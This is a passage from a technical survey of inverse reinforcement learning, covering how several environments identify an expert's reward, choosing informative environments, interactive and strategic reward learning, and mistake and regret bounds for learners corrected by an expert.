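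As before, a constant remains free, because adding $c$ to every value in $v_1$ and $c(1-\gamma_1)/(1-\gamma_2)$ to every value in $v_2$ always gives another solution. If nothing else is free, the reward is known up to a constant, and Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this definition into a test that a computer can run. Let $P_{i,a}$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when

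$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 P_{1,a_1} & I - \gamma_2 P_{2,a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 P_{1,a_k} & I - \gamma_2 P_{2,a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1.$$

The rank is the number of independent equations. It depends only on the environments, so the learner can run the test before consulting the expert. The rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials with randomly generated transitions, 18 states and five actions. A 100-square grid also passed when its two versions differed only in how often a random step replaced the intended one, 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other.

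### A pair that fails

The original junction and the rebuilt one, where road 1 leads to C and road 3 to A, fail the test. Suppose the expert has $\beta = 5$ and cares about places. It takes road 1 with probability 0.946 at the original junction and 0.006 at the rebuilt one, so $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first is −1. The value of being at the junction is the same in both cases, so the equation for road 1 gives $0.9\,(v(A) - v(C)) = 1$, and arriving at A is worth 1.11 more than arriving at C. If the expert cared about roads, its probabilities would not change and the same equation would give a difference of zero.

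But road 2 leads to B at both junctions, so adding 1 to the reward for arriving at B and subtracting 0.9 from the reward for choosing road 2 doesn't change what the expert does at either. To find out how the 0.4 divides between the road and the place, the learner needs a junction where road 2 leads somewhere else. A junction where road 1 leads to B, road 2 to C and road 3 to A would reveal all the differences in reward between the places.

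Even then, no arrangement of the roads would show whether every place was worth 1 more and every road 0.9 less. Each trip consists of one road and then one place, so the two changes cancel. Rolland and colleagues prove more generally that if part of the state changes independently of the expert's actions and the rest of the state, no number of environments in which this remains true can determine the reward up to a constant. For example, an expert who enjoys sunshine and one who doesn't will make the same choices if neither can affect the weather.

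This ambiguity is often harmless. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the expert's behaviour in two environments gives optimal behaviour in a third exactly when watching the expert in the third would not narrow down the reward further. Watching the expert at the original and rebuilt junctions is enough to act optimally at any new junction where only road 2 leads to B.

Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where a random wind pushes the agent. After they had observed experts under four different wind distributions, further experts added nothing. The recovered reward was not the true one, but it produced the optimal policy under a new wind distribution. They also used a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies independently of its decisions. Two versions of the model with different volatility gave a rank of 552, below the 799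 required for identification, but were enough to predict the firm's behaviour at a much higher volatility. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, the two versions determined it exactly, with no free constant.

Changing only the discount factor can also work. At a discount factor of 0.5, the reward of 1.11 for arriving at A is worth 0.56 at the junction, while a reward of 1 for choosing the road is still worth 1. The choices of a patient expert and an impatient one with the same reward therefore give different information about that reward. In the 100-square grid, varying the discount factor was enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

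Two environments can also pass the test and still be too similar to be useful. Suppose roads 1 and 3 swap destinations only one time in a hundred. An expert who cares about places then takes road 1 with probability 94.4% instead of 94.6%, and the learner would need tens of thousands of observations to notice the difference. Cao and colleagues note that the accuracy of the recovered reward depends on how close the system of equations is to losing another independent equation. They measure this by the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest. If the learner has only estimates of the transitions, a small error can also make a failing pair appear to pass. To guard against this, Rolland and colleagues require the second-smallest singular value to be at least about 2.5 times the error in the transition matrices when there are four actions and the discount factors are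 0.9.

### Measuring what an environment reveals

These results assume that the learner knows the expert's exact policy in each environment. Villin and colleagues ask which environments the learner should choose when it sees only a limited number of trajectories. In each of $n$ rounds, it picks an environment from the list and watches $m$ trajectories there. The aim is low suboptimality in every environment on the list. They include the bonus for randomness in the value, so suboptimality compares the learner with the soft-optimal expert rather than a perfect one.

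They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a) = \theta^\top f(s,a)$, with unknown weights $\theta$. In their experiments, each state-action pair has its own feature, so any reward can be written this way.

Let $V_P(\theta)$ be the highest value, including the bonus, that a policy can achieve in environment $P$ under the weights $\theta$. Its slope with respect to one weight equals the amount of that feature the soft-optimal policy collects on average. The matrix of second derivatives,

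$$M_P(\theta) = \nabla^2_\theta V_P(\theta),$$

describes how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to a change in the weights. Villin and colleagues use this curvature as their measure of information. If a small change in a weight would noticeably change what the expert does, the learner can estimate that weight from a few demonstrations. If the curvature is zero in some direction, no number of demonstrations will help.

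If each destination at the junction has its own weight, the curvature for a destination is $\beta p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the expert goes there. With $\beta = 5$, this is 0.25 for A, 0.22 for B and only 0.03 for C, because the expert almost never goes to C. Closing the road to A raises the curvature for C to 0.52, about 17 times as much. Raising all the weights by the same amount has zero curvature whether the road to A is open or closed.

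Directions with zero curvature come from potential shaping and from rewards in states that no policy can reach. The directions orthogonal to all of these form the environment's identifiable subspace. This subspace does not depend on the true weights, so the learner can compute it in advance from a policy that acts at random. The environments on the list have a joint identifiable subspace $U$ of dimension $d_U$.

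To estimate the weights after $k$ rounds, the learner minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[V_{P_i}(\theta) - \theta^\top \hat{f}_i\right],$$

where $\hat{f}_i$ is the average total of each feature in the expert's trajectories from round $i$. Unless the limit on the size of the weights gets in the way, the minimum is where the learner's own soft-optimal policies would collect the same features as the expert did, added up over the rounds. Before the comparison, the learner removes the part of each round's data that lies outside that environment's identifiable subspace. This part contains only luck in the transitions, which could otherwise pull the estimate in directions about which the environment reveals nothing.

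### Choosing the next environment

Let $M_{1:k}$ be the sum of the curvature matrices from the first $k$ rounds. The information gain of an environment is the largest ratio between what it would add in some direction and what the learner already has there:

$$g_k(P) = \max_{v \in U,\, v \neq 0} \frac{v^\top M_P v}{v^\top M_{1:k}\, v}.$$

Suppose the learner has spent ten rounds at the original junction. Another round there has a gain of 0.1, while a round with the road to A closed has a gain of 1.9. The gain from closing the road drops to 0.65 after one such round and 0.39 after two. After ten such rounds, it falls below 0.1 and the original junction is the better choice again.

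Villin and colleagues prove that, once the estimate is good enough, the learner's suboptimality in each environment is at most that environment's information gain multiplied by a factor shared by all environments. This bound is therefore highest in the environment with the largest gain, which justifies choosing that environment next.

The gains depend on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know, so it calculates the gains from its estimate of the weights. With little data, a bad estimate could send it to the wrong environments. It therefore begins with a warm-up, in which it visits the environments in turn until it has enough information in every direction of $U$. In theory the warm-up can be extremely long, because the information required grows with the fourth power of the trajectory length. With the settings in Villin and colleagues' experiments, the formula gives a warm-up of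 more than ten billion rounds. Their experiments have 100 rounds, so they set the length of the warm-up by hand, usually to a third of the budget.

If the warm-up takes no more than half the budget, then with high probability the suboptimality in every environment on the list is at most of the order

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{nm},$$

ignoring logarithms. The number $d_\star$ measures how noisy the expert's trajectories are compared with the information they contain. It equals $d_U/\beta$ if the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, and can be larger otherwise.

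Doubling the number of trajectories therefore halves the bound. The error in the weights shrinks more slowly, roughly as one over the square root of the number of trajectories. But near the true weights, the loss grows only with the square of that error, because the policy for the true weights is optimal and small departures from it add little loss.

The length of the list affects the warm-up but not this rate. But a learner that keeps visiting all the environments in turn may waste most of its budget. If only one environment is informative, this learner's guaranteed rate is only $d_\star |\mathcal{P}|/(nm)$, where $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of environments. With 100 environments and 20 identifiable dimensions, that is five times worse than the rate above.

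The guarantee also covers environments that are not on the list, but the bound for these has a second term that more demonstrations do not reduce. This term depends on how much behaviour in the new environment is affected by directions that no environment on the list reveals. For example, if the list contains only the original junction and the one with roads 1 and 3 swapped, the learner may do badly at a junction where road 2 leads to C. Even choosing well from the list can't prevent this unless the list includes another junction.

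### Tests on random environments and mazes

In their first experiment, Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and five actions. In each of 100 rounds, the learner saw one 100-step trajectory from an expert with $\beta = 20$. They varied how much the environments in a set differed, measured by the angles between the directions each one leaves unidentified. When all ten environments gave the same information about the reward, every method did about equally well. In the most varied sets, the learner that chose environments by information gain from the first round did best.

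They then tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. All the original environments had deterministic transitions, while the new ones were random. The table gives the largest suboptimality across the new environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

| Method | "Uniformly diverse" sets | "Arbitrarily diverse" sets |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
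| Information gain after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier environment design method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the middle column, the four methods that learned a reward from several environments have similar results, perhaps because those sets of environments were less diverse than intended. Villin and colleagues aimed for an angle of about 0.79 radians on the measure that matters for identifying the reward, but the finished sets averaged only 0.03, compared with 0.57 for the "arbitrarily diverse" sets. A reward learned in a single environment also did worse in new environments than a policy copied from one. A reward may lose its expected advantage in transfer if it still contains the ambiguity of its original environment.

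The second experiment used 100 mazes on a 7-by-7 grid. The expert collected reward by waiting at any of three goals, whose values the learner did not know. When the learner chose mazes by information gain without a warm-up, it needed 20 trajectories to reach the same suboptimality as it did with 100 trajectories when visiting the mazes in turn. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 trajectories. The advantage remained when the list contained only five or 20 mazes.

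In about a third of the mazes, walls cut the expert off from every goal, and the learner often chose these mazes on purpose. If such a maze is otherwise open, the expert wanders at random. This shows that the squares it can reach are all worth the same, since it would favour any better ones. In a solvable maze, the expert heads for a goal, so the learner sees much less of how it values the other squares.

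The warm-up that the theory requires only slowed the learner down. On the most varied sets in the first experiment, using a third of the budget for the warm-up increased the final loss by about 15%, and using the whole budget roughly tripled it. Villin and colleagues suggest that the selection rule may not need a warm-up because it already starts by choosing environments that cover new directions.

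They also tried choosing all the environments in advance, using zero for every weight instead of an estimate. This suits a laboratory that can book its expert only once. Choosing in advance did nearly as well as the adaptive rule on the random environments, but on the mazes it did worse than visiting each environment in turn.

The earlier environment design method in the table, from Kleine Buening and colleagues, chooses environments by the learner's expected loss. A large expected loss in an environment shows that the learner is missing something important, but not how much a demonstration there would reveal about it. They found that the method beats random choice, but gave no guarantee on the number of demonstrations. It is also slower, because in round $k$ it solves on the order of $k|\mathcal{P}|$ planning problems to choose an environment. With 100 mazes, that is on the order of 5,000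 in round 50. The information-gain rule instead reuses policies the learner has already computed. Both methods estimated the reward in the same way in the comparison, so the differences in the table come from the choice of environments.

### An expert who responds to the learner

In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, the learner changes the expert's environment by acting in it. The two share one reward that only the expert knows. At the start of each episode, the learner commits to a policy $\pi^1$. The expert sees it and responds with a policy of its own, and the learner then observes either the whole response or a single trajectory. If $a$ is the learner's action and $b$ the expert's, the expert faces the transition probabilities

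$$P_{\pi^1}(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_a \pi^1(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

Suppose the learner controls gates at the junction and opens two roads at a time. If it opens the roads to B and C, it finds out which of them the expert prefers. Opening only one road at a time would teach it nothing, because the expert would have no choice to make.

At the other extreme, suppose the learner's policies can produce any transition probabilities and the expert is exactly optimal. Then for any true reward, there is a learner policy and an optimal expert response to it that together rule out all other rewards, except rescaled or shifted versions of the true one and constant rewards, which fit any behaviour. Because this policy depends on the true reward, the learner can use it to check a guess but not to find the reward directly.

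The paper's algorithm for exactly optimal experts therefore has the learner pick a reward at random from those that fit all the responses so far, play its part of the best joint policy for that reward, and use the expert's response to rule out more rewards. The learner's average loss per episode falls to zero if the expert breaks ties at random and if, whenever a guessed reward leads to a poor joint policy, the expert has some optimal response that the guess would not predict. The learner with a single open gate violates the second condition.

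In one experiment, the learner and the expert jointly controlled a cart on a 7-by-7 grid with three hidden rewards. At each step the learner unlocked two of the four doors around the cart, and the expert tried to move it through one. Within a few episodes, the interactive learner had a much lower loss than a learner that had seen the expert's response to only one policy. In another test, the expert was soft-optimal with $\beta = 10$, a value the learner did not know, and the learner saw only trajectories. Seeing more trajectories under the same learner policy improved the reward estimate, but much less than seeing trajectories under new policies.

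A noisy expert also creates a conflict between learning and cooperating. With $\beta = 1$ and all the gates open, the expert at the junction collects an average reward of 0.64. A learner that knows the rewards would open only the road to A, which guarantees a reward of 1 but reveals nothing further about what the expert wants.

### When one policy is never enough

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a learner whose interests differ from the expert's. Their example is a ranger who plans patrols without knowing what poachers value. The ranger knows its own reward and commits to a random patrol, and the poacher, who acts as the expert here, chooses a soft-optimal response. Each interaction is a single choice by both sides. If the learner takes action $a$ with probability $\mu(a)$, the expert takes action $b$ with probability proportional to

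$$\exp\left(\beta \sum_a \mu(a)\, r(a,b)\right).$$

The expert's response depends only on its average reward under the learner's policy, so different rewards with the same average lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the ranger patrols the north half the time, and going south is always worth 1 to the poacher. Going north might be worth 2 without a patrol and 0 with one, or it might be worth 1 either way. In both cases the average is 1, and the poacher goes north half the time. If the ranger then patrols the north every day, the poacher goes there less than 1% of the time in the first case (with $\beta = 5$) and still half the time in the second.

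Watching the poacher for longer under the half-time patrol would not help the ranger predict this. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games the same problem arises for every policy the learner fixes in advance. However many responses it observes, it cannot guarantee, with probability above one half, a loss below a certain positive level. In these games the learner can only mix the environments its own actions create and cannot produce arbitrary ones, so this doesn't contradict the result for cooperative games.

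Using several policies can remove the ambiguity. In the example, the difference between the poacher's average rewards for north and south changes linearly with the share of days on which the ranger patrols the north, so the poacher's responses to two different shares are enough to work out the response to any other. Bergerault and colleagues give an algorithm that repeatedly chooses policies whose responses will be informative about the expert's reward. After $K$ interactions, its loss is at most of order $d/\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features in the expert's reward. They also show that no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{d/K}$ in the hardest games.

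Halving the loss therefore takes about four times as many interactions, whereas in Villin and colleagues' bound it takes twice as many trajectories. One reason is that the learner here maximises its own reward, not the expert's. A small error about the poacher can make the ranger choose a completely different patrol plan, and the resulting loss can be proportional to the error rather than to its square. In simulations of ordinary games and of wildlife protection, choosing policies actively gave the learner a better estimate of the expert's reward and better results against the expert.

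## Corrections given only when the learner errs

A learner that works on someone's behalf often has to take each task as it comes, whereas a ranger can choose where to patrol. The person may step in only when the learner makes a serious enough mistake. Amin and colleagues ask how often the person has to step in.

For example, a person's working day includes getting coffee, driving to work and dealing with colleagues. Each task has its own goal, but the person brings the same concerns about health, money and morals to all of them. In task $t$, the expert therefore maximises $\theta^* + R_t$, where $\theta^*$ is the personal reward and $R_t$ is the task reward. The learner knows the environment and $R_t$ but not $\theta^*$. It proposes a policy, and it makes a mistake if the policy's value falls short of the optimum by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. The expert demonstrates the optimal policy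 only if the learner makes a mistake.

An adversary may choose the tasks, even in response to the learner's earlier proposals, so a limit on the number of mistakes has to hold for every possible sequence of tasks. The expert has to judge every proposal, but only with a yes or no. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable, partly because a loss the expert doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake.

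Personal rewards in this setting lie between −1 and 1, and values are averages per step, not discounted totals. With a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 therefore allows a discounted total loss of 1.

### Policies as vectors

Expected reward is linear in occupancy, so the learner can describe each policy by a vector $x$ that lists how often it visits each state. The policy's value is $(\theta^* + R_t)\cdot x$. If $x_t^*$ is the optimal policy's vector, a proposal $x_t$ loses

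$$(\theta^* + R_t)\cdot(x_t^* - x_t).$$

Each environment then reduces to a set of vectors, and the learner chooses from one set after another under a hidden linear reward. The mistake bound depends on $d$, the number of unknown entries in $\theta^*$, not on the number of vectors in each set. If one state serves as a reference with a reward of zero, $d$ is the number of states minus one. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $d$ is the number of features, however many states there are.

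### Acting on the centre of an ellipsoid

The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in $d$ dimensions, that always contains $\theta^*$. It starts with the smallest one that encloses every possible personal reward. In each task it takes the centre $c$ as its estimate of $\theta^*$ and proposes the best policy for $c + R_t$. If the expert says nothing, the ellipsoid stays the same. If the expert corrects the learner, two things are true:

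$$(\theta^* + R_t)\cdot(x_t^* - x_t) > \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad (c + R_t)\cdot(x_t^* - x_t) \leq 0.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the proposal was a mistake, and the right-hand one because the proposal was the best choice under the learner's estimate. Subtracting one from the other removes the task reward:

$$(\theta^* - c)\cdot(x_t^* - x_t) > \epsilon.$$

So $\theta^*$ lies on a known side of a hyperplane through the centre. The learner discards the other half, encloses the remaining half in the smallest possible ellipsoid, and uses that ellipsoid's centre as its next estimate.

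At the junction, C is the reference place, and A and B are worth 1 and 0.4 as before. The learner knows only that both values lie between −1 and 1, so it starts with a circle centered at (0, 0). The table assumes the learner breaks ties badly.

| Task | Estimates for A and B | Proposal | Loss | Correction | New estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All roads open | 0 and 0 | C | 1 | A | 0.47 and 0 |
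| Road to A closed | 0.47 and 0 | C | 0.4 | B | 0.47 and 0.54 |
| All roads open | 0.47 and 0.54 | B | 0.6 | A | 0.73 and 0.29 |

After three corrections the learner has the right ranking, but it gets the third task wrong even though that task is the same as the first, which the expert has already demonstrated. The first demonstration showed that A is at least as good as both B and C, but the algorithm used only the comparison with its own proposal, C. It also ignores the expert's silences. A practical learner could remember the comparison with B and the silences too.

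### How many mistakes the learner can make

The proof of the mistake bound tracks the volume of the ellipsoid. A standard result from linear programming shows that each cut through the centre multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$. The product $(\theta^* - c)\cdot(x_t^* - x_t)$ exceeds $\epsilon$ but becomes negative if any discarded reward replaces $\theta^*$, so every discarded reward differs from $\theta^*$ by more than $\epsilon/2$ in some entry. A small region around $\theta^*$ therefore always survives, and it contains a ball of radius $\epsilon/4$, which stops the volume from shrinking forever.

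The initial ellipsoid is a ball of radius $\sqrt{d}$, so the volume can fall by a factor of at most $(4\sqrt{d}/\epsilon)^d$. Taking logarithms, the number of mistakes $M$ satisfies

$$\frac{M}{2(d+1)} \leq d\log\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad M \leq 2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}.$$

For $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 1,065 mistakes, no matter how many tasks follow. Halving the tolerance adds only about 150. The number of unknowns matters much more. With 100 states and a separate reward for each, the bound is about 119,000.

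No learner can avoid all mistakes. Amin and colleagues describe an adversary who draws each entry of $\theta^*$ at random between −1 and 1, then asks about one entry at a time. The learner chooses between an option worth nothing and one worth $\theta^*_j + R_j$, where $R_j$ is the task reward. At first $R_j$ is zero, so the learner has no better than an even chance of choosing correctly. The expert's reaction then shows roughly whether $\theta^*_j$ is positive. If it is, the adversary sets $R_j$ to −0.5 the next time that entry comes up, which makes the learner's chance even again.

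The learner makes about $d/2$ mistakes in each pass through the entries until the remaining uncertainty is close to $\epsilon$. Any learner therefore makes at least on the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ mistakes in the worst case. A learner that chooses the tasks can run the same binary search itself, but one demonstration then advances the search for all states at once. With $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the proof guarantees only that the learner makes at least about five mistakes, far below 1,065.

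Much of this gap comes from the ellipsoid. Each new ellipsoid takes in rewards that earlier corrections had ruled out, and with $d = 10$ a correction may remove as little as 4.4% of the volume. If the learner instead keeps the exact region that its corrections allow and acts on that region's centre of gravity, each correction removes at least $1/e$ of the volume, as in Zhang and Parkes's method for choosing incentives. The rest of the proof still works and gives

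$$M \leq \frac{d\log(4/\epsilon)}{\log\left(e/(e-1)\right)} \approx 2.2\,d\log\frac{4}{\epsilon},$$

or about 80 mistakes in the example. This matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The drawback is that the region gains a face with every correction, and its centre of gravity is much harder to compute than the centre of an ellipsoid.

Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, study rewards that depend on fixed characteristics, such as a patient's age and weight. They adapted the ellipsoid method, with an expert who demonstrates only after the learner proposes something suboptimal, and compared it with methods that make a small adjustment after each demonstration. The ellipsoid method had the better theoretical bound but needed more demonstrations in their experiments.

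### Making few mistakes without knowing the reward

After the three corrections in the table, the learner estimates A at 0.73 and B at 0.29. If every later task offers the same three open roads, it will never err again, so it will receive no more corrections and its estimates will never improve. A long period without corrections may therefore mean only that the tasks are easy.

Amin and colleagues prove that the learner's estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward $\theta^*$ in every entry if no possible task could make the learner err again, however it breaks ties. Suppose a task deducts 0.73 from the reward for A and offers only A and C. By the learner's estimate both are now worth nothing, but A is really worth 0.27, so the learner may choose C and lose 0.27. A task of this kind exists for every entry that is wrong by more than $\epsilon$, but a learner that doesn't choose its tasks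 can't ensure that it comes up.

The learner can create these tasks itself if it is able to set the task reward, even when the environment is fixed. It sets $R_t = -c$, so that all policies look equally good to it. Any mistake it then makes improves the estimate, and the mistake bound limits how often this can happen. Once no policy loses more than $\epsilon$ under this task reward, the error in each entry is at most

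$$\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{(K-1)/2}}{\text{spread}(X)},$$

where $K$ is the number of policies and the matrix $X$ has their vectors as columns. The spread is the smallest singular value of $X$ after subtracting the average column from each column, and it is small if the policies hardly differ in some direction. At the junction the spread is 0.58, so the error is at most $1.7\epsilon$. If the road to A led there only one time in ten and otherwise to C, the limit would rise to about $14\epsilon$, because even a large error about A would barely change the value of taking that road.

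$K$ can be extremely large, but the result also holds for a small selection of policies that differ widely. It is harder to ensure that the learner breaks ties in a way that leads to a mistake, because the learner can't know which way that is. To get around this, the learner can keep the same task reward and propose each of the selected policies in turn. Either the expert corrects one of them, or the expert stays silent after every proposal, which means the estimate is already accurate enough.

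### When the expert shows a single run

So far the expert has judged and demonstrated whole policies. In practice, it would more likely watch the learner carry out the task once and respond with one run of its own. Chance affects how well a single run turns out, so the expert can't judge the policy by the reward that run collects. Amin and colleagues have it check each action instead. An action $a$ in state $s$ is an error if

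$$Q^*(s,a) < V^*(s) - \epsilon.$$

The expert then demonstrates from the state where the error occurred. A run from the start might be useless or even misleading. Suppose that only one run in ten reaches a junction that leads to high rewards, and the learner errs only there. Errors then occur only in lucky runs, and even with a wrong turn, such a run may earn more than a typical one. If the expert started again, it would probably miss the junction, so its run would not show the correct turn. That run would also probably earn less than the learner's, which might lead the learner to discard the wrong half of the ellipsoid.

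Starting from the error avoids both problems. If the learner's policy $\pi$ takes a wrong action in $s$, then

$$V^\pi(s) \leq Q^*(s,\pi(s)) < V^*(s) - \epsilon,$$

so the whole policy loses more than $\epsilon$ from that state. The learner can treat the state as the start of a new task and use the ellipsoid algorithm as before.

One run is only a sample of the expert's behavior, so a cut based on it could remove $\theta^*$. The learner therefore waits for a batch of corrections, averages them and makes one cut. Each demonstration must also be long enough that the steps after it hardly matter, which takes 48 steps with a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1. The bound on mistakes grows to the order of $d^2/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms, so halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ roughly quadruples it.

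### When the expert's choice is always visible

A navigation service can suggest a route and then see which route the driver takes. It knows each route's length, traffic and number of turns, but not how much the driver cares about each of these features. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) calls this problem contextual recommendation. As in the earlier problem, the learner picks from a new menu of vectors in each round, and the hidden reward $\theta^*$ stays fixed. Unlike in that problem, the learner sees the expert's best choice every round, even when its own choice was only slightly worse.

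With this feedback, the learner can aim to limit its regret, the total loss over all rounds, which is a stricter goal than limiting the number of mistakes above a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, a learner can lose 0.09 in every task without being corrected, so its total loss can grow without limit. Suppose instead that B is worth between 0 and 1, and an adversary always offers a choice between B and something worth exactly what the learner thinks B is worth. If the learner's estimate is always the midpoint of the remaining range, it loses at most 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and so on. It may make infinitely many mistakes, but its total loss is at most 1.

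The same subtraction as in the ellipsoid proof turns each round into a cut. Let $p_t$ be the learner's estimate and $\delta_t$ the expert's choice minus the learner's. Then

$$\theta^*\cdot\delta_t \;\leq\; (\theta^* - p_t)\cdot\delta_t \;\leq\; 2r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the distance from $\theta^*$ to the cut through $p_t$. The factor 2 appears because the vectors on the menu have length at most 1. The learner therefore needs estimates for which the distances $r_t$ have a small sum.

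Gollapudi and colleagues point out that standard cutting methods don't guarantee this. The ellipsoid method soon finds a cut that passes close to $\theta^*$, but later cuts may be far from it again. One of their algorithms has a total loss of order $d\log T$ over $T$ rounds. It widens the remaining region by $1/T in every direction, then acts on the centre of gravity of the widened region. A different choice of centre removes the dependence on $T$, but the bound is then of order $d^{2(d+1)}$, which is $10^{22}$ for $d = 10$.

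### Closing the gap in total loss

Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, study the same problem under a different name. They estimate that the centre-of-gravity method takes at least on the order of $d^5T^3$ operations per round, because the region gains constraints over the rounds. Their method also has a total loss of order $d\log T$, but it stores only an estimate and a $d \times d$ matrix, so the number of operations per round does not grow with $T$.

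Sakaue and colleagues also prove a lower bound with an adversary who asks about a different entry of $\theta^*$ each round. Each entry is positive or negative with equal chance, and the learner can't infer its sign from earlier answers. If $\theta^*$ and the vectors on the menu have length at most 1, each entry is $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$, and the learner loses $1/\sqrt{d}$ per round on average, or $\sqrt{d}$ over $d$ rounds. They state the bound as order $d$ because they allow longer vectors.

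Several papers closed the remaining gap in the second half of 2026. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026) reached a total loss of order $d$, independent of $T$, but its method needs computation per round that grows like $T$ to a power proportional to $d$. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reached the same order with about $d^2$ operations per round, plus the computation needed to find the best option on the menu. An AI system called Cogentic, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, found that paper's main result from a single prompt.

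The algorithm starts with $p_1 = 0$ and the identity matrix $H_1 = I$. If $v_t$ is $\delta_t$ scaled to length 1, the update is

$$s_t = \sqrt{v_t^\top H_t^{-1}v_t}, \qquad H_{t+1} = H_t + \frac{\tau}{s_t}v_tv_t^\top, \qquad p_{t+1} = p_t + \alpha H_{t+1}^{-1}v_t,$$

with fixed numbers $\alpha$ and $\tau$. The matrix grows in directions where the learner has already received corrections, so its next steps in those directions are shorter. Let $D_t^2 = (p_t - \theta^*)^\top H_t(p_t - \theta^*)$ be the squared distance to the hidden reward, measured with this matrix. Cai and colleagues show that

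$$\alpha r_t \;\leq\; \left(D_t^2 - D_{t+1}^2\right) + \alpha^2 s_t^2.$$

A large $r_t$ therefore brings the estimate closer to $\theta^*$, apart from the last term. The trace of $H_t^{-1/2}$ limits how much that term can add up to. It starts at $d$, can't become negative and falls by at least $\tau s_t^2/4$ in each round, so all the $s_t^2$ together sum to at most $4d/\tau$. Adding up the rounds gives

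$$\sum_t r_t \leq \frac{D_1^2}{\alpha} + \frac{4\alpha d}{\tau}.$$

With $\alpha$ and $\tau$ both of order $1/d$, the right-hand side is of order $d$ for any number of rounds.

*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) was the first paper to match the order of the lower bound, $\sqrt{d}$. It bounds the learner's regret on average over the learner's random choices. The bound has a constant of $2^{21}$, so it is about 6.6 million for $d = 10$. The paper leaves open whether a learner could achieve this order in polynomial time.

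Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues answered that question a month later in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (2026) by changing the algorithm of Cai and colleagues. Each addition to $H_t$ also increases the measured distance to $\theta^*$, so the original algorithm must keep additions small. The new algorithm removes an addition once the estimate has moved far enough along its direction, which allows larger additions. It is deterministic, runs in polynomial time, and keeps the total loss below $13\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 10$, this upper bound is about 41, and the lower bound is about 3.2.

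The same algorithm works when the expert only corrects losses above $\epsilon$, because the learner can skip every round without a correction. Each correction then corresponds to a loss of more than $\epsilon$. In the units of Amin and colleagues, where $\theta^*$ can have length $\sqrt{d}$, this limits the number of mistakes to about $13d/\epsilon$. For $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this limit is slightly worse than the ellipsoid bound. For the example with 100 states, it is about 12,600, compared with 119,000 for the ellipsoid bound, but the ellipsoid bound would be smaller if $\epsilon$ were very small.

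### What a bounded total loss leaves open

A learner can make infinitely many mistakes even if its total loss is bounded, as the example with B shows. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) proves that the number of mistakes is finite if, under some weights, not necessarily the true ones, the expert's choice beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin in every round. This condition holds, for example, if routes differ only in whole minutes and whole numbers of turns, both within fixed limits, and the driver always has a single best route.

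Nor does a small total loss mean that the learner has found $\theta^*$, as Cai and colleagues point out.

The expert also doesn't have to choose perfectly, but then the learner's loss has to be measured against what the expert actually did, because a learner whose expert always picked an option worth zero would learn nothing about better ones. Sakaue and colleagues show that if the expert's losses add up to $\Delta$, the learner's extra loss grows only with $\sqrt{\Delta}$, ignoring logarithms. Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, removes the dependence on $T$ and obtains a total of order $\sqrt{d} + d^{1/4}\sqrt{\Delta}$. Cai and colleagues' algorithm only requires the expert to do at least as well as the learner in every round. But an expert who accepts every recommendation meets that condition, and the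 learner's measured loss is then zero however bad its recommendations are.

Competing with the best available option is much harder with this kind of feedback. Gollapudi and colleagues consider a learner that recommends a list of $L$ options to a user, who then picks something at least as good as the best of them. With $A$ options on the menu, their algorithm's total loss is of order $\frac{A}{L-1}\,d\log T$. If the learner lists 11 out of 100 options, this is about ten times the loss it would have if it saw the best choice every time. If the list has only two options and the menu grows exponentially with $d$, any algorithm's total loss grows in proportion to $T$ until it is exponential in $d$.

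## Signals that only say stop

Someone who can only press an emergency stop does not show the learner a better action, unlike a driver who ignores a navigation service's recommended route and takes a better one.

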